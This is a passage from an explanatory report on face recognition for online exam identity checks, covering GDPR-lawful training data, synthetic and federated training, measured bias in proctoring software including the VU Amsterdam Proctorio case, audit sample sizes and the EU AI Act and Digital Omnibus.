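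Ten selfies from each of 3,000 students would increase WebFace4M by less than 1%, so they are unlikely to change average accuracy much. They could still improve accuracy with laptop cameras and bedroom lighting, which are less common in web photographs, but neither team tested this.

The legal difficulty concerns the people in the original training set. *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 real datasets used for face recognition. Companies never released three of them, and ten more are no longer available from their creators. The ten include WebFace260M, the parent collection of WebFace4M, which Boutros and colleagues still listed as accessible in 2023. Copies often still circulate. For example, MS1MV2, a cleaned version of the withdrawn MS-Celeb-1M, is still available. Networks trained on a dataset also keep working after its creators withdraw it.

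Withdrawal does not prove that a dataset was unlawful, but a developer subject to the GDPR needed a legal basis for training on these faces and had to inform the people concerned unless an exception applied. A university that buys the finished network avoids using its own students' faces but relies on those of strangers, most of whom probably don't know that their faces were used. If the network still contains personal data, the university should check where that data came from, as the EDPB expects of anyone who deploys another company's model. The university therefore has to ask the supplier whose faces it trained the network on, as well as whether it trains on students.

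### A small group of volunteers

No published test appears to give the accuracy of a face recognition network trained only on images of people who consented. The closest thing to a dataset built for legal compliance relies on an exception other than consent. Haffar, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2023), in *Multi-Task Faces (MTF) Data Set*, used a search engine to collect pictures of 640 celebrities and kept only the pictures in the public domain or under suitable Creative Commons licences. They argue that the celebrities had "manifestly made public" this data, which Article 9(2)(e) allows others to process.

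This argument is weak because a licence settles the copyright, which usually belongs to the photographer, and the person pictured may have had no say in it. The court in the Erfurt case also held that publishing a photograph does not publish the biometric data that software can extract from it. The dataset's accuracy figure is also of little use to an exam supplier. The best network identified the right celebrity 79.87% of the time in a carefully selected set of 5,246 pictures of 240 people, but choosing among known people is a different task from checking a new student against her template.

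An experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues gives a better idea of how much a small group can add. They trained a network on 9,000 people from CASIA-WebFace, then trained it further on 1,000 others. On the benchmark IJB-C, at a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, the false rejection rate fell from 15.2% to 11.2%, a reduction of about a quarter. The 1,000 added people had 47 pictures each on average, far more than a student is likely to provide. The starting network was also weak by current standards, and a supplier that starts with a better one has fewer errors left to remove.

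### Training on students' own devices

In federated learning, a server sends the current network to each participant's device. Each device trains the network on the pictures stored there and returns the new weights. The server averages the weights from all the devices and sends out the updated network for the next round. Aggarwal and colleagues ran 200 rounds.

The standard version of this method fails when each phone holds only its owner's face. Training on the phone can bring the embeddings of the owner's pictures closer together, but the phone has no pictures of other people to push them away from. The easiest way to meet this training goal is to give everyone nearly the same embedding. In the experiment with 1,000 extra people, the model trained with standard averaging accepted only 14% of genuine pairs on IJB-C, down from 85% before the extra training.

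Aggarwal and colleagues solved this by having each phone also send the server a vector representing its owner. After every round, the server moved vectors that were too close together further apart. The resulting network had a false rejection rate of 11.8%, achieving 86% of the improvement that came from pooling the pictures. In 3,000 genuine logins at these rates, the original network would wrongly refuse 457 students, the federated one 354 and the pooled one 337, so leaving the pictures on the phones would lead to 17 more refusals than pooling them. The 2021 experiment used celebrity pictures to simulate the phones, and the researchers left adapting a network to selfies for future work.

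More recent evidence comes from other tasks. In *Accurate and Private Diagnosis of Rare Genetic Syndromes from Facial Images* (2025), federated training across several sites kept at least 90% of the performance of pooled training. Losing a tenth would be serious for identity checks, because a network that had accepted 95% of genuine pairs would then wrongly reject roughly three times as many. *Safeguarding Privacy* (2026) reports that federated training was more stable than pooled training at detecting when online learners lose concentration, and ended with a lower training loss. Universities could also act as the participating sites. Each would hold many students' faces, which would avoid the problem of phones that each hold only one.

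Federated learning reduces the damage from a leak at the supplier, but much of the personal data remains. The pictures stay on the devices, the server holds a vector for each student that works much like a template, and the updates may reveal information about the pictures used to compute them. A supplier that runs this training for its own product is still a controller, even if it never stores the pictures, and needs the same legal grounds as for pooled training.

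Federated learning also makes later checks harder, because the supplier cannot look at the pictures that caused errors. If a student withdraws and the network has to be retrained, the supplier needs the other students' devices again, and some of those students will have graduated or replaced their phones.

### How to make a face that belongs to nobody

Synthetic training sets have improved quickly. Wu and colleagues list an average accuracy of about 75% for models trained on SynFace, a dataset from 2021, across five standard benchmarks where guessing would score 50%. Models trained on their own largest dataset from 2025 reach 94.9%, compared with 94.8% for CASIA-WebFace.

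Their generator, Vec2Face+, works in several steps:

1. A ready-made recognition network converts real faces from WebFace4M into embeddings of 512 numbers, and the generator learns to rebuild each picture from its embedding.
2. The program draws new lists of 512 random numbers and checks that they are far enough apart to represent different people. The generator turns each list into a face.
3. Small random changes to a list produce more pictures of the same invented person, and additional controls vary the pose and image quality. Each person gets about 50 pictures.
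4. The program discards any picture that is too similar to a real person in WebFace4M.

The table gives the share of genuine pairs accepted at a false acceptance rate of 0.01%, as measured by Wu and colleagues. The VFace datasets are synthetic.

| Training set | Pictures | People | IJB-B | IJB-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace4M (real) | 4 million | 206,000 | 95.3% | 96.8% |
| CASIA-WebFace (real) | 0.49 million | 10,600 | 78.7% | 83.4% |
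| VFace10K | 0.5 million | 10,000 | 82.9% | 85.8% |
| VFace20K | 1 million | 20,000 | 83.5% | 84.3% |
| VFace100K | 4 million | 100,000 | 72.2% | 68.8% |
| VFace300K | 12 million | 300,000 | 85.6% | 88.3% |

With about half a million pictures, the synthetic set does better than the real one on these two benchmarks, but with 4 million it does far worse, with a false rejection rate of 28% on IJB-B compared with 5% for WebFace4M. Enlarging the synthetic set does not reliably help, since the version with 100,000 people scores below the one with 10,000.

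Accuracy with synthetic data also depends heavily on how the model is trained. When Vidal and colleagues and Wu and colleagues trained on real data, their scores on IJB-B differed by less than four percentage points. With an earlier version of Vec2Face, Vidal's team measured 62% and Wu's team 84%. With another generator, DCFace, Vidal's team measured 80% and Wu's team 42%, although Vidal's team used more than twice as many pictures. One published score is therefore not enough for a supplier to choose a synthetic dataset.

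### Whose faces trained the generator?

Vec2Face+ was trained on the 4 million real pictures in WebFace4M. A developer who may lawfully use those pictures would get a much better recognition network by training on them directly. Without that right, the developer may not train the generator on them either. The generator's main legal advantage is that its developer can share artificial faces instead of real ones. This protects the people in WebFace4M from further copying of their pictures, but training the generator on those pictures still needed its own legal basis.

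Other generators have the same problem. The generator behind Arc2Face, the best synthetic dataset in Vidal's comparison, used about 42 million real pictures. Vidal and colleagues say it was not designed mainly to address concerns about scraped faces. Damer and colleagues, who recommended synthetic data as a way around the GDPR's burdens, used a generator trained on photographs from Flickr.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues call synthetic data an "ethically imperative alternative" to real faces. Their requirements include that the generator should use no real faces, or only those of people who consented. But the two datasets they rank highest, VariFace and VIGFace, come from generators trained on CASIA-WebFace, a set of real faces that its creators no longer distribute. As training data, VariFace slightly outperforms CASIA-WebFace on average. Part of the improvement may come from two other ready-made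 networks that VariFace uses, which had their own training data.

If the synthetic faces resemble no real person, the GDPR probably does not apply to them, and a university or supplier can store and share them freely. *SynthFaces* (Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues, 2026) measures how far each generated face is from the nearest real one in the training data and reports the mean, but even a large mean distance could hide a few close copies. Wu and colleagues discard every face above a similarity limit, which gives better protection but depends on a recognition network to detect the resemblance.

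Synthetic faces are less useful for testing. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) compares 24 models' scores on two synthetic datasets with their scores on real benchmarks. Overall accuracy differed by about 3 percentage points on average, but the false rejection rate at a false acceptance rate of 0.1% differed by 11 or 12 percentage points. A university could not rely on such a test to find out whether its system refuses 2% or 5% of honest students. *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition* (2026) describes a dataset of 14,889 artificial people, each with a document-style portrait and a live picture. Recognition systems rank in much the same order on this dataset as on real data, but its pictures of each person vary less, which is likely to make false rejections look rarer than they are.

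### Good averages, bad results for some groups

The network trained on VFace10K's synthetic faces did better on IJB-B than the one trained on the real faces in CASIA-WebFace, but much worse for some groups. Wu and colleagues ran both networks on a test that balances eight groups by sex and ethnicity and controls for pose, brightness and image quality. At a very loose threshold, with a false acceptance rate of 10%, the network trained on real faces accepted between 98.8% and 99.8% of genuine pairs in every group. The one trained on synthetic faces accepted 94.9% for white women and 82.2% for Asian women. It therefore falsely rejected 17.8% of genuine pairs of Asian women, compared with 0.7% for the network trained on real faces.

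CASIA-WebFace gave more even results than the synthetic set, which is surprising because about 85% of the real people in it are white. Generating equal numbers of faces from each group may not be enough to even out the results, because a generator cannot supply variety that was missing from the real faces it learned from. Karpukhin and colleagues produced a dataset almost evenly balanced by ethnicity and sex, using a generator trained on about 50,000 embeddings of real faces. For combinations of age and ethnicity that were rare among the real faces, the generated people looked too much alike, and the researchers had to remove many of them.

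Identical twins are another weak point. On a test with pairs of twins, only one of the 11 synthetic datasets led to a score above 50%, at 50.15%, while WebFace4M led to 64.2%. Wu and colleagues suspect this is because generators make the invented people clearly different from one another, so the datasets contain no relatives. Few students have a twin who could sit their exams, but a twin would be harder to detect than most impostors.

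A supplier can address such gaps by asking volunteers from the affected groups for pictures, which requires far less data than collecting pictures of everyone. A university would still need to test whether the gaps had closed for its own students.

### What scarce pictures of children do to accuracy

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Age Assurance Data Access Study* (2026) examines this problem for software that estimates age, using a literature review and interviews with suppliers, users, academics and charities. Interviewees reported that datasets of adult faces cover millions of people, while those of children cover tens or at most hundreds. Developers need a parent's consent for younger children, and have to verify the child's age and the adult's right to consent.

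The study links this shortage to errors around legal age limits. In tests by the US standards institute NIST, Yoti's software was the most accurate for ages 6 to 17, with an average error of about two years. An error of that size can make a 12-year-old pass for 14, or a 16-year-old for 18. Yoti's internal tests gave an average error of 1.2 to 1.3 years, but NIST used visa photographs, so the figures are not directly comparable.

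It is harder to tell how much of the error comes from a lack of data. Yoti collected children's pictures with parental consent and now leads the NIST ranking for under-18s, which suggests that such pictures help. But children of the same age also look different, and no training set can remove that variation. The department expects diminishing returns, though it found no measurements of how accuracy improves as a dataset grows, and the suppliers it consulted offered no estimates. Some interviewees also doubted that more pictures alone would solve software's problems with darker skin in poor light.

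These results concern estimating age, not recognising a particular pupil. The shortage could affect recognition differently, because a school that enrols a pupil at 13 and checks her face at 15 needs a network that can cope with two years of growth. Developers can train a network to do this only with pictures of the same children at different ages. Synthetic data does not yet solve this problem. The department identified none that could fill the gap, and Borsukiewicz and colleagues excluded artificial children's faces from their review as too specialised.

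### When the GDPR costs accuracy

A rule against pooling the selfies of adults taking online exams probably lowers average accuracy only slightly, because the network learns most of what it needs from other people's faces. The software can also reduce errors without any training by prompting a student to turn on a lamp, take a second picture or replace an outdated enrolment photograph.

This weakens the case for training on exam selfies under legitimate interests, because that legal basis requires the processing to be necessary. The supplier would have to explain why a ready-made network is not good enough. The most convincing evidence would come from testing the network on consenting students' selfies before and after adding student pictures to its training set. Ready-made networks depend on scraped faces, but training on student pictures would not normally avoid that intrusion, because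 a supplier will normally add the pictures to such a network rather than replace it.

The GDPR reduces accuracy much more if developers have to apply it just as strictly to the faces used to train the ready-made network. DigiFace, a synthetic dataset rendered from 3D models, shows how large the loss could be if they used no photographs from the web. In Vidal's comparison, a network trained on DigiFace accepted 36% of genuine pairs on IJB-B, while one trained on WebFace4M accepted 95% at the same threshold. In Wu's comparison, the DigiFace network accepted only 5%. Those error rates are too high for any exam system, although a better rendering method might reduce them.

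Paying volunteers is another option. One participant in the UK study estimated that collecting faces costs about £50 per person, and another considered the figure sensible. At that price, recruiting as many people as there are in WebFace4M would cost about £10.3 million. The cost could be higher, since WebFace4M has about 20 pictures of each person, taken in many different places. A large training set can therefore be built with consent, but it is expensive, and accuracy suffers mainly when nobody is willing to pay. According to the UK study, which looked at smaller databases for age estimation, fees from software developers are unlikely to cover even the cost of collecting those databases, and there is a case for considering public funding.

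Accuracy loss is hardest to avoid for children and small minorities. Ready-made networks are trained on too few of their faces, synthetic face generators reproduce the shortage, and there may be too few volunteers to correct it. Students from these groups may benefit more than others from training data that includes people like them, but they would also be easier to identify in it.

### Voices and typing

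No comparable figures appear to have been published for voice or typing, so it would be unsafe to assume that the results for faces apply to them. The UK study mentions voice analysis and keyboard dynamics as ways to estimate age, but focuses on faces because the evidence for them was much better.

A supplier of typing recognition may need less data from other students, because a tool like TeSLA's compares each student's typing with her own earlier keystrokes. Other people's recordings matter more for voice recognition, since TeSLA's voice tool relied on a shared statistical model, but it is not known how much students' recordings would have improved that tool.

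## The VU Amsterdam exam case: checking a system for bias when records are few

A face system that works well on average can still fail some groups more often, and the best evidence of this comes from a university's own exams. VU Amsterdam had to look for that evidence after Robin Pocornie, a master's student in bioinformatics, complained that exam software kept failing to find her face because of her dark skin. The case is about using the software on students, not training it. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided the case under equal treatment law rather than the GDPR, but the outcome depended on records that the GDPR requires universities to limit.

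### "Face not found"

Pocornie took her exams at home in 2020–21 with Proctorio's monitoring software, which checked whether her webcam picture contained a face before showing her the questions. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022) summarises her complaint that she often got messages such as "face not found" or "room too dark" and several times lost access to the questions during an exam. She told Times Higher Education that she also had to sit with a lamp shining in her face (*University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'*, 2023).

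Times Higher Education described the software as face recognition that checks whether the right student is taking the test. The Institute examined face detection, which checks whether a picture contains a face. Detection does not identify the person, so it does not produce special category biometric data.

A recognition system also has to detect a face before comparing it with a template. If detection fails in 3% of genuine attempts and the system wrongly rejects 2% of the rest at the comparison stage, almost 5% of honest students will be unable to log in. A supplier that reports only comparison errors leaves out more than half of these failures.

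### Who had to prove what

If a student presents facts that make discrimination plausible, EU equal treatment law requires the institution to prove that it did not discriminate. Pocornie had no effective way to examine the software, so the Institute let her rely on more general evidence, following rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. The Institute cited research showing that face detection generally works less well on darker skin, and VU's acceptance that the software had sometimes inconvenienced her. In an interim ruling in December 2022, it held that this was enough to presume discrimination and gave VU ten weeks to respond. No earlier complaint about an algorithm had led to such a presumption.

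VU's evidence until then was weak. Proctorio had told the university that an outside study had found no sign of discrimination, but the study was not public and nobody could check it. VU had also concluded from its log data that Pocornie had no exceptional trouble logging in. The Institute found these data incomplete, partly because they lacked a sufficient comparison with other students. VU thought an unstable internet connection was a better explanation than skin colour, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022).

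VU then submitted a statistical report, and in October 2023 the Institute ruled in the university's favour. It found that Pocornie had no more problems than other students, and that causes such as a poor connection or her glasses explained a slow check in one exam and a restart. It did not rule out that the software could discriminate in other situations. NL Times noted in *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* (2023) that the ruling is not binding.

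Proctorio published some of the figures in its *Response to RTL Nieuws*. Pocornie got into 14 of her 15 exams within a minute and into the other after a two-minute delay. During that delayed login, she told Proctorio's support staff in a chat that her glasses were the problem, and she got in after adjusting or removing them. There were no chat transcripts from her other exams, so Proctorio concluded that she had got into each of those in one or two attempts.

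Login times can miss the problem she complained of. A student who switches on a lamp before logging in may pass in under a minute, and her log entry will look the same as the entry of a student who needed none. The sample of 15 logins is also very small. One delay in 15 is a rate of 6.7%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 32% (a 95% confidence interval).

One of VU's own professors had written the statistical report. The Racism and Technology Center, which supported Pocornie, asked the digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom to analyse it. Bits of Freedom argued that the report did not prove the software was free of discrimination. Its *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023) also criticises the Institute for looking at her case in isolation. The Institute had reason to, since she had complained about her own treatment, but its ruling does not settle whether the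 software worked less well for VU's dark-skinned students as a group.

VU won because it had logs. If it had deleted them all, it could hardly have rebutted the presumption of discrimination. Strict deletion protects students from leaks, but it can also make it impossible for a university to defend itself or for a student to show what went wrong.

The university did lose on one point. It had waited seven months to deal with her complaint, which the Institute attributed to racial discrimination, according to *'VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint'* in Ad Valvas, VU's independent newspaper. In *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), VU Amsterdam apologises to her but mentions only a lack of care. Proctorio explained in *Our commitment to our principles* that it later ended its contract with VU because of how the university had handled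 the complaint.

The Institute did not blame VU for failing to test the software for bias beforehand, because the university was under pressure from the pandemic and had relied on Proctorio's information. A university buying exam software today could not use that excuse.

### Differences measured in real exams

Researchers at the University of Louisville in the US tested Respondus Monitor, made by the company that also supplied Bocconi. In *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022), they examined its reports on about 357 students who took exams in four large science courses in autumn 2020. The software flags events such as a missing face, then ranks each recording as low, medium or high priority for the teacher's review. The researchers sorted the students into three groups by skin tone, using photographs from the start of the exam.

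| Average per student | Darker skin (41 students) | Medium (187) | Lighter (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of exam with face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |
| All flags | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| "Missing from frame" flags | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of exam time flagged | 7.64% | 3.33% | 1.56% |

Students with darker skin were also significantly more likely to receive a medium or high priority score. Men and women differed little overall, but women with darker skin received 5.6 times as many flags as women with lighter skin.

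To find out whether behaviour explained the gap, the researchers watched the 298 recordings that were still available. They saw possible cheating in 12, none of which showed a Black student. The software had given eight of those 12 a low priority. Noise and movement did not differ significantly between the groups. Light came from behind or the side somewhat more often for students with darker and medium skin, which may explain part of the gap.

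Lighting and skin tone are not entirely separate explanations, though. If software needs more light to detect a face with dark skin, the message "room too dark" describes how the disadvantage arises. Proctorio correctly argues that face detection depends on lighting for everyone, but this does not show that everyone needs the same amount of light. A fair test would photograph people with different skin tones in the same room while gradually dimming the lamp.

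The Louisville figures show how often the software flagged students, but not how often it was wrong, because the researchers did not count how often each student really left the picture. Their skin tone labels were also imprecise. When two researchers independently classified 40 photographs on a six-point scale, they chose the same category only 47% of the time, so the team merged the six categories into three. The researchers could not watch about a sixth of the recordings because the software deletes the data of students who graduate or leave.

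In *Watching the watchers*, Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues (2022) tested face recognition instead. They reverse-engineered four exam programs used by most US law schools and compared the recognition model in the most popular one with the best ready-made models. The program's model performed significantly worse, and the software flagged people with certain skin tones more readily for cheating. Because the researchers had access to the model, they could test it without any university's exam records.

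All these results concern systems in use. They do not reveal which training pictures, if any, caused the differences.

### What an audit needs and the GDPR removes

An auditor who wants to compare how often a face check wrongly refuses different groups needs the following records.

| Record | What it is for | Why it may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of failed and successful attempts | Repeating the comparison and looking for causes such as poor light | The university no longer needs them for the exam check, so storage limitation requires deletion |
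| Outcomes, including decisions by staff to overrule the software | Counting wrongful refusals | The university deletes its logs, or never recorded what staff decided |
| Model version and threshold | Separating the current system's errors from those of an older one | The supplier did not record them |
| Group labels, such as skin colour or disability | Comparing groups | The exam check does not need them, and they are usually special category data |

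Version numbers and thresholds describe the software rather than a student, so data minimisation does not justify failing to keep them. The conflict between data minimisation and checking for bias is greatest for pictures and group labels. The university deletes the pictures and avoids collecting the labels to protect its students.

The problem is also common outside education. For *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) interviewed 14 data professionals from Dutch public and semi-public bodies. They often lacked data on the characteristics they wanted to test. Even an organisation that already held such data for another purpose could take years to establish whether it was allowed to use them to test for discrimination.

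A log entry that reads "refused" also does not show whether the person was an impostor, so somebody has to check the person's identity in another way before counting the refusal as an error. If staff check only the refusals, the university learns nothing about impostors whom the software accepted. Weerts recommends that organisations ideally establish the truth for a random sample of cases, each with the same chance of selection.

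### How many attempts are enough?

Suppose a university wants to know whether its face check wrongly refuses 2% of one group and 4% of another. The usual formula for the number of genuine attempts it needs from each group is:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

- $n$ is the number of attempts per group.
- $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two false rejection rates, here 0.02 and 0.04.
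- $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 if the university accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists.
- $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84 if it wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

The result is 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 attempts per group. On average, the software would refuse 23 of them in one group and 46 in the other.

Small tests can easily give false reassurance. If a system refuses none of 100 genuine attempts, its true refusal rate could still be close to 3%, because a system with that rate has a 5% chance of refusing none. Larger differences are much easier to detect, and about 135 attempts per group would be enough to tell a 2% refusal rate from a 10% one.

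Bias is harder to detect when the affected group is a small minority. At a university with 3,000 students, a 5% minority has 150 members. If everyone logs in once, the university has only about a one in four chance of detecting that the group's rate is 4% rather than 2%. Adding more students from the majority hardly helps. Even with an unlimited number of them, the university would need about 750 attempts from the smaller group, or five exams per member.

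It would need more than that, because the same students tend to fail repeatedly. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required sample size by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of attempts per person and $\rho$ measures how similar one person's results are. With ten attempts each and an assumed $\rho$ of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the 1,140 attempts become about 4,220 in each group, from 422 students.

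A statistically significant difference does not by itself establish unlawful discrimination. Weerts explains that a rule or practice that disadvantages a protected group can be lawful if it has a legitimate aim and is suitable and necessary for achieving it. A university would have to explain, for instance, why it did not use another exam method that caused fewer wrongful refusals. In *Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen* (2026), its summary of the Weerts report, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights concludes that such measurements alone can neither prove nor prevent discrimination.

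### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for providers and deployers. A provider develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses it. In an exam check, the supplier is normally the provider and the university is the deployer.

The act classifies software that monitors students for prohibited behaviour during tests as high-risk. Its separate list of high-risk biometric systems excludes verification whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. A 1:1 check at login is therefore not high-risk merely because it uses biometrics. But if the software keeps checking faces during the exam to detect impostors, it is monitoring for prohibited behaviour and probably falls under the rule on exam monitoring.

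In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the duties for stand-alone high-risk AI systems, including exam monitoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls this the most consequential of the amendments, which took effect on 27 July. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national supervisory structures were late.

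| Rule | What it requires or allows | Applies |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition (Art. 5) | Bans systems that infer students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Sensitive data for bias testing (Art. 4a) | Allows providers and deployers to use special category data under strict conditions | Already |
| Data quality (Art. 10) | Providers must use relevant and sufficiently representative data for training and testing, and examine them for bias | From 2 December 2027 |
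| Documentation (Art. 11) | Providers must describe the training data, the system's version and its accuracy for relevant groups | From 2 December 2027 |
| Logs (Arts. 12, 19 and 26) | The system must record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months | From 2 December 2027 |

A system on the market before December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. If it is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

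The logging duty does not require anyone to store selfies or record skin colour. Data protection law can also shorten the six-month period. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Act does not change the GDPR, apart from Article 4a and one other provision.

Six months would have been too short for Pocornie, because VU took longer than that just to start dealing with her complaint. Her case had reached the Institute by 18 July 2022, when a member of parliament asked the education minister about it, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2022). That was almost a year after the end of the academic year in which she took the exams.

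Under Article 18 of the GDPR, a student can ask the university to keep her data when it would otherwise delete them, if she needs them for a legal claim. This right does not cover her classmates' logs, which the university must compare with hers. A university should therefore calculate the average login time and failure rate for each exam before deleting the individual entries.

### The new legal ground for bias testing

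Before the July amendments, a Dutch university that wanted to test for racial bias had few options. Weerts identified explicit consent as the most generally available exception in the GDPR. No general Dutch law allowed universities to rely on substantial public interest for discrimination tests. The original AI Act permitted such tests, but only for providers of high-risk systems.

The amended act declares that detecting and correcting bias is a substantial public interest. The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* now covers deployers as well, and also providers of systems that are not high-risk. A university can therefore use it to test its own face check. It must meet several conditions:

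- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective enough.
- The university limits reuse and access, and protects the data with measures such as pseudonymisation.
- No other party receives or accesses the sensitive data.
- The university deletes the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

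In January 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked legislators to keep the strict necessity requirement, according to the National Law Review. The final text applies it to deployers too. The university still needs a legal basis under Article 6.

Synthetic faces would probably not work well enough to measure false rejections, because error rates on them differ too much from those on real faces.

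The permission covers correcting bias as well as detecting it, so a supplier might use it to retrain a model on faces from a group that the model often rejects. On the broad reading of Article 9, the permission could provide the exception that suppliers otherwise lack, but it would not cover general product improvement. The supplier would first need evidence of bias and reason to think that no other data could correct it. The ban on access by other parties makes it hard for a university to hand over its students' templates or skin colour labels, so the supplier would probably have to recruit people itself.

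Once the supplier has corrected the bias, it also has to delete the sensitive data it used, so it cannot use that data to check whether the bias returns in the next version. It would need new data or a test set with a different legal basis, such as explicit consent.

### Testing with fewer records

Universities and suppliers have several ways to test for bias without keeping every student's pictures.

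| Method | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test set from volunteers | How error rates differ between groups and model versions under known conditions | What happened in a particular student's exam, or how well the system works for people who did not volunteer |
| Short-lived logs with pictures | Why recent attempts failed | Anything about a complaint that arrives after deletion |
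| Aggregate results | Whether failure rates differed between groups in real exams | Why they differed, or whether one student's refusal was a mistake |
| Outside auditor | That somebody without a stake in the result has checked the method | Anything the available data do not support |
| Dataset documentation | Whether the training data contained few or no people from a group | How accurate the finished system is for that group |

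A **volunteer test set** gives the most control. Students can state their own skin tone or disability, and take pictures with and without glasses or a lamp. A participant in the UK age assurance study estimated a cost of £50 per person. At that rate, recruiting two groups of 422 students would cost about £42,000, which several universities using the same product could share. The supplier must not train on these pictures, because the model would then do better on them than on pictures of new students.

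**Short-lived logs** do not have to include a picture from every login. If a system refuses 60 of 3,000 logins, the university could keep those 60 pictures and a random 300 from successful logins for four weeks. Staff would confirm who was in each picture, record the lighting and camera position, and then delete the images. They need the successful logins for comparison, because poor lighting explains the refusals only if it was less common in successful logins. To avoid the breach that eCampus committed by keeping unmatched pictures, a university would need to define bias testing as a separate purpose and show why it needs the pictures for four weeks.

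**Aggregate results** need only the number of attempts and wrongful refusals for each group and model version. Universities can also combine these figures without sharing face images. If eight universities each had 150 students from a minority group, one exam per student would give 1,200 attempts, which could be combined if all eight used the same model version and threshold. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has advised schools to build up expertise together and set criteria for software suppliers, according to Computable. Very small numbers can still reveal personal data. If a course has only two students with a certain disability, a table showing one refusal in that group may let classmates guess who was refused.

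The university also needs a source for the group labels. Weerts suggests that government organisations could, under strict conditions, work with Statistics Netherlands, which has legal authority to use some sensitive data for research. The statistics office could link exam results to its own records and return only totals. But records of migration background are a poor substitute for skin colour, much as Onfido's passport data were for ethnicity.

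Article 4a's ban on access by other parties is an obstacle for an outside auditor. It is unclear whether an auditor under contract to the university counts as another party. The safest arrangement is for the auditor to write the test program and the university to run it on its own computers, so that the auditor receives only the totals. The auditor should publish the method and results, which was not done for the outside study that Proctorio relied on in the VU case. Weerts adds that general measures of a model's quality do not show how many people it wrongly selects at the threshold in use, so a university should ask for false rejection rates at its own threshold.

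Documentation of the training data is the easiest evidence to obtain and requires no student data. It can show a university that a supplier trained its model on hardly any dark-skinned women or teenagers. However, it is a poor substitute for a test, because a model trained on a mostly white dataset such as CASIA-WebFace can still give fairly even results across ethnic groups.

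## The Digital Omnibus: proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed a two-part package on 19 November 2025. EU legislators have adopted the part that amends the AI Act, which includes the new permission to use sensitive data for bias testing. The other part, known as the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR and is not yet law. The Council of the EU, where member state governments vote, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to its press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position.

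Four of the proposed changes matter for recognition systems in education. The table compares the Commission's proposal with the joint opinion that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) adopted in February 2026. Clifford Chance's *EDPB and EDPS opine on bold changes to European digital regulation* (2026) is the source for both. The Council column draws on KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a statement by the research association Science Europe, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

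| Provision | Use or training | Commission | EDPB and EDPS | Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest for AI | Both | Article 88c confirms it as a possible legal basis, subject to a balancing test | Possible already, so no special article needed | Kept, as Article 88bis |
| Incidental sensitive data | Both | New Article 9 exception for data left over in AI development and operation | Welcome, but the scope and safeguards need work | Kept, for data that nobody collected on purpose |
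| Biometric verification | Use | New Article 9 exception where verification is under the person's sole control | Welcome, but not where a less intrusive method works | Kept, with new safeguards |
| Scientific research | Both | First definition in the GDPR, which includes research with a commercial aim | Supported, with clearer limits | Kept, with changes |

### Why the Commission and the Council want this

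The Commission wants to simplify EU digital law, cut administrative work and make European companies more competitive. On AI, its main argument is legal certainty. Data protection authorities already accept that developing AI can be a legitimate interest, but companies often find this basis hard to rely on in practice, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), by the think tank CERRE, counts the new article among the proposal's real gains because this uncertainty has held back European developers. CERRE also warns that parts of the package could bring back fragmentation. One likely source is a clause in the Commission's version that lets member states require consent for AI training, so a supplier could face different rules for students in Madrid and Milan.

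The Council's first draft, in February 2026, left out the definition of research, an omission EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April the Council rejected the article on AI training, as a Brussels news service reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Five weeks later, a draft of 21 May again allowed AI developers to rely on legitimate interest, as Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*.

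Some governments thought the drafts had become too strict. In the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text (P2B, GDPR, e-privacy/cookies, cyber)* (2026), one member state objected to the removal of Article 88c and to extra requirements for biometric verification, and asked whether the package still simplified anything. Ireland, which chaired the Council by October, defended the final position on similar grounds. White quotes the Irish minister Thomas Byrne as saying the measures would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation".

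### Would legitimate interest become easier to use?

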